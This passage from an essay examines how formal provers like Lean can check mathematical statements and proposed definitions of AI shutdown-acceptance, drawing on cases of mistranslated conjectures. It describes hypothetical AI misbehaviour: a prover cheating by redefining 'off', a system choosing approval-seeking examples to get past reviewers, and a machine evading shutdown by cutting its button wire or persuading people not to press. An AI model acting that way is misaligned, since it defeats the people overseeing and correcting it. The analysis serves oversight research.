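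Vague wording caused similar trouble with problem 728. In January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a proof by Aristotle, a prover from the start-up Harmonic. As *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) relates, the proof settled one version of the problem, and at first it wasn't clear whether Erdős had meant that version. (People now regard the problem as fully resolved.)

A statement can also contain an unintended assumption, which may make it easier to prove. The Lean version of problem 124 had one, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it, so the proof also covers the intended claim. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found similar faults in a widely used set of competition problems. One Lean statement assumed three facts that the 1990 contest problem didn't provide, and another was impossible to prove because it was missing a pair of parentheses.

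Other statements include cases that a human reader would silently skip. Problem 978 originally asked whether infinitely many values $f(n)$ of a polynomial $f$ of degree $k$ are "$(k-2)$-power-free", meaning not divisible by the $(k-2)$th power of any prime. If $k$ is 3, such values have no prime divisors, so they must be 1 or −1. A cubic polynomial takes those values only finitely often, so the answer is trivially "no". Several attempts to formalize the problem led people to add conditions, including that $k$ is greater than 3.

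Some of these faults are easier to notice than others. A one-line proof or disproof of a conjecture that has resisted experts for decades makes people suspicious. A typing error that makes a statement unprovable may lead only to a long failed search, which looks the same as a hard problem. The fault is hardest to notice when the prover proves something close to the intended claim, because the result looks like success. This is a particular danger for definitions of agency, since the main candidates agree on easy examples but disagree about ones like the frozen chess network.

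### How often translations go wrong

*Formal Conjectures* reports that its library held 7,559 statements and that its maintainers had fixed 291 faults that kept a statement from expressing the intended claim, or about one for every 26 statements. The true number of faults may be higher, since the maintainers could count only the ones they found. The ratio isn't an error rate for machines, because people wrote the early entries by hand, while most recent contributors use AI tools.

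In at least 83% of these cases, the informal statement was clear but the Lean version was wrong. Other faults came from informal statements that left something out or didn't match what their author intended, and these are harder to fix for a Lean expert who doesn't know the subject. With definitions of agency or correction, most faults would probably come from the informal versions, because those are unclear.

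The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which includes many unproved conjectures, provides a better test of automatic translation. A machine translated several hundred of these conjectures into Lean, and AlphaProof Nexus resolved 44. *OEIS Open* (2026) reports that people reviewed all 44 and found no faulty translations. If one translation in ten had been wrong, and the wrong ones were no harder to resolve, the chance of finding no errors among 44 would have been $0.9^{44}$, or about 1%. The error rate for such statements is therefore probably well below 10%, although *OEIS Open* reports that some errors are expected in the full set. These conjectures are also easy to translate, because everybody agrees on what most of the words mean.

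Reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics check whether each contribution to DeepMind's library is a faithful translation. Contributors also write test statements, which should be provable if a definition is right. Someone who defines "prime", for instance, could add that 7 is prime and 1 isn't. The library has 2,144 such tests. AlphaProof and other systems also regularly try to prove and disprove statements across the library, and the people who inspect the results mostly find faulty statements, where a contributor wrote something other than what they meant.

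Language models can also compare a Lean statement with the original prose. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) prompts a model to look for one category of error at a time. It gives the model three worked examples and instructs it to report only clear, concrete errors and to flag the case for review if it isn't confident. A judge like this should be good at catching a dropped condition. It would help less with an ambiguous word like "density", because each meaning gives a Lean statement that is faithful to something a person might have meant.

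### A right statement with a different proof

Even when the statement is right, the proof people read may not be the one the computer checked. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Lean version settles two of the four alternatives in the official description of the prize problem. It used the statement that people had already written for DeepMind's library, with only technical changes, so nobody had to rely on OpenAI's account of what it had proved.

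But Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the Lean proof differs from the written one. In one lemma, the written proof controls a function using four additional derivatives of another function. The corresponding Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker. They claim that the Lean check is no evidence that the written proof is right, but they don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

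They show the same effect with a much simpler example. A user wants to prove that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. The user's proof factors it as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and declares both factors nonnegative. Both steps are wrong, because the correct factorization is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$ and $x - 1$ is negative when $x < 1$. When the user asked GPT-6 Astra to translate this proof into Lean, it returned a correct proof using the right factors. Lean accepted it, so the user could have concluded that their own argument was correct.

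Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. This means no program could faithfully translate every text, though people manage to translate ordinary ones. Lakatos's teacher repaired the definition of a polyhedron by asking which step of the proof the hollow cube broke. Researchers trying to improve a definition this way could repair the wrong step if they followed a written explanation that didn't match the checked proof.

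### Definitions that machines supply

A machine did supply a definition in a recent proof about matching whole numbers to distinct multiples, another question from Erdős. ChatGPT had drafted an argument that wrongly assumed a certain map sent different inputs to different outputs. While translating the argument into Lean, Aristotle found the gap and devised a variation of the map that worked. The human mathematicians discovered the error only after the Lean proof was finished, and had to translate that proof back into ordinary language to find out what had happened. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) uses Aristotle's definition.

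That definition had exact requirements. Any map that sent different inputs to different outputs and fitted the rest of the argument would have met them, and Lean could confirm that this one did. A computer can't check a definition of "agent" in this way unless people first write down what they need the concept for.

Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspected OpenAI's model had posed some of the problems it solved, because the problems were so specialised or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer when a magazine asked about this. Even if the mathematicians are right, new questions in familiar terms are easier to produce than new concepts. Epoch's test accepts only problems that people can state with Mathlib's definitions or short additional ones. To enter a question about corrigibility, somebody would first have to define corrigibility, which is the step in dispute.

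### What carries over to a human-blind prover

All the strong systems in these cases learned from human text. Epoch's agents could also consult 476,000 mathematics papers. *OEIS Open* found that access to such a collection made no difference to accuracy on its conjectures, but the models had already learned from human writing. These results therefore don't show how strong a prover would be if it had learned nothing from people. The closest example of such a prover is still the agent of Ota and colleagues, which worked only in propositional logic.

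Some of what happened would carry over to a human-blind prover. Lean's guarantee doesn't depend on where a proof came from, and such a prover would prove a badly written statement just as readily as AlphaProof does. It could find that the extra assumption in problem 124 is unnecessary, since that is a fact about the proof. Aristotle's repair of the faulty map is also purely mathematical.

A human-blind prover could not compare a statement with its source, because that requires reading what people wrote. People would have to do the checking themselves or use a second system that models people. By contrast, when Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about the lemma, it found the mismatch between four and five derivatives in less than three and a half minutes. DeepMind's maintainers also use language models to check Lean statements against the texts they came from.

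### One round with "accepts shutdown"

Some researchers might accept that limit and divide the work, so that people write the definitions and the prover draws the consequences. A toy definition shows how this would go. Time passes in steps, numbered from 0. Let $p_t = 1$ if somebody presses a shutdown button at step $t$, and let $r_t = 1$ if the machine is running at step $t$. Both are 0 otherwise. People write that a machine accepts shutdown if

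$$p_t = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; r_{t+1} = 0,$$

so that it is off one step after every press. They ask the prover to find a machine that accepts shutdown.

The prover returns a machine that is off from the start. The proof takes one line, since a machine that never runs isn't running after a press. Lean accepts the proof, and the machine is safe by the definition. But a person reading the answer sees at once that they wanted a machine that works until somebody presses the button. They add a second condition, that $r_t = 1$ if nobody has pressed the button before step $t$.

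The prover now returns a machine that runs until the button is pressed, stops for one step, and then starts again. If somebody presses at step 3, the machine is off at step 4 and running again at step 5. This satisfies both conditions, so a person has to notice that shutdown should last. They change the first condition to require $r_t = 0$ at every step after a press. The prover can then show that, for any sequence of presses, only one pattern of running and stopping meets the definition, which is a very small characterization theorem.

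However, the definition doesn't cover what the machine does while it is running. Suppose it cuts the wire to its button at step 0. No press ever reaches it, so it runs forever. Whether it violates the definition depends on whether $p_t$ stands for a finger on the button or a signal in the machine, and nobody had thought to say. The prover can't find this flaw, because the model has no wire. Somebody who knows that buttons have wires has to add one, just as somebody had to know that attackers alter encrypted votes. (After that comes the machine that persuades people not to press, which the definition would need some psychology to exclude.)

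The prover helped with the first two flaws only because people asked it for examples. If they had instead designed a sensible machine and asked whether it accepts shutdown under the first definition, the prover would have correctly answered "yes", and nobody would have learned that a machine that never runs also qualifies. Asking for the shortest program that meets a definition is better, because machines that do nothing have short programs. People can also write tests, as DeepMind's contributors do, such as "a machine that is always off does not accept shutdown". The prover would have refuted this test under the first definition, but tests catch only flaws that someone has already thought of.

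### Auditing a prover that doesn't know its auditors

The strongest reason to want a prover that doesn't model people for this work is that people could trust their own reactions to its answers. *Thoughts on Human Models* gives the example of an AI that designs a city's transit system, which people test on invented cities before building anything. If the AI doesn't model people, a design that looks good to them is probably a good transit design, but if it does, the design may look good because the AI has learned what they approve of.

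Checking proofs doesn't need this argument, because Lean's kernel checks them mechanically, however persuasive they sound. Epoch's set-up is also designed for systems that try to cheat. Only the Lean source of a proof leaves the sealed environment where the model works, and a separate program confirms that it proves exactly the trusted statement. The program also rejects any proof that changes a definition the statement depends on. Without this check, a system could prove that a machine accepts shutdown by redefining "off" to include everything.

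The kernel can't check whether people chose the right definition, and the prover has some influence over that choice through the examples it returns. A machine that stays off and a machine that restarts both satisfy the second version of the shutdown definition. A system that sought approval, and could predict what its users would like, would return the machine that stays off. People would be satisfied and would never repair the definition. A prover that picked between the two at random would return the restarting machine half the time, so people who asked for five examples would see it at least once with probability $1 - 1/2^5$, or about 97%.

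Additional reviewers are also more valuable when their mistakes are independent. Suppose a definition has five flaws and a reviewer notices each one with probability 0.8. They find all five only $0.8^5$, or 33%, of the time. Two reviewers with independent mistakes would both miss a given flaw 4% of the time, and together would find all five 82% of the time. But if a system chose its answers to get past the first reviewer, the second would probably miss much of the same evidence. Independence is becoming harder to ensure, since AI tools help write most new statements for DeepMind's library and help people review them. A model that misreads a phrase when it writes a statement may misread it again when it checks the statement.

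Even with a human-blind prover, repeated repair favours definitions that only look right. People stop repairing the shutdown definition after several rounds because the examples look fine, but any flaw that never shows up in an example is still there.

The strongest provers available today aren't human-blind, so researchers who use one give up some of this advantage. They could recover part of it by sending the prover only formal statements, with names like "machine" and "shutdown" replaced by arbitrary symbols, and reading only its Lean output. The prover would still have learned a great deal about people in training, but its input would contain fewer clues about what the researchers hoped to see.

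### Answers of one word

Yudkowsky has discussed a more restricted machine, an oracle that only answers whether a statement is provable. If a checker inside the system verifies a proof before each "yes", every "yes" is correct. A one-word answer also leaves very little room for manipulation, and the system can influence it only by withholding a proof.

This safety has a drawback in the shutdown example. When people ask whether any machine accepts shutdown under the first definition, the oracle correctly answers "yes" but doesn't show them the machine that never runs. To find the flaw, they would have to think of that machine themselves and ask about it specifically.

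People could usually recover a machine's program from the oracle one binary digit at a time. They would ask whether some program of 1,000 digits that begins with 1 meets the definition, then use the answer to choose the next question, and so on for about 1,000 questions. These questions mostly determine which machine people end up seeing, so the oracle can't simply pick a flattering one. However, an oracle that answers few questions is safe partly because people learn little from it, and 1,000 answers can carry as much information as the program itself, so most of that restriction is gone.

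### The speed of reading

People also check proofs slowly. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a contest called First Proof, whose second round needed thirty expert referees to judge 39 solutions from four AI systems, with two or three referees per solution. At that rate, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would need between 1,444 and 2,166 reports. One person checking five pages a day would need about 230 working days to get through the unreleased 1,147-page proof.

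Lean shortens this work considerably. Once it has checked a proof, a reader needs to understand only the technical terms in the theorem's statement, as a mathematician points out in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*. Understanding those terms may take minutes for a well-known conjecture. For a theorem about a new definition of correction, it is most of the work, and the statement may rest on many other definitions that somebody has to read. A reader can also know that a theorem is true without understanding why. Bloom calls his summaries of Astra's five proofs placeholders, because nobody has yet properly digested the arguments.

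Suppose a prover derives 1,000 consequences of a proposed definition every night, and a researcher can judge 50 a day. If one consequence in 100 reveals a flaw and the researcher picks 50 at random, there is about a 60% chance that none of them does. A machine could choose the 50 instead, but it would need a model of the researcher to predict which consequences will seem wrong to them. Sorting the consequences from shortest to longest requires no such model, and it would have put "a machine that never runs accepts shutdown" near the top of the list.
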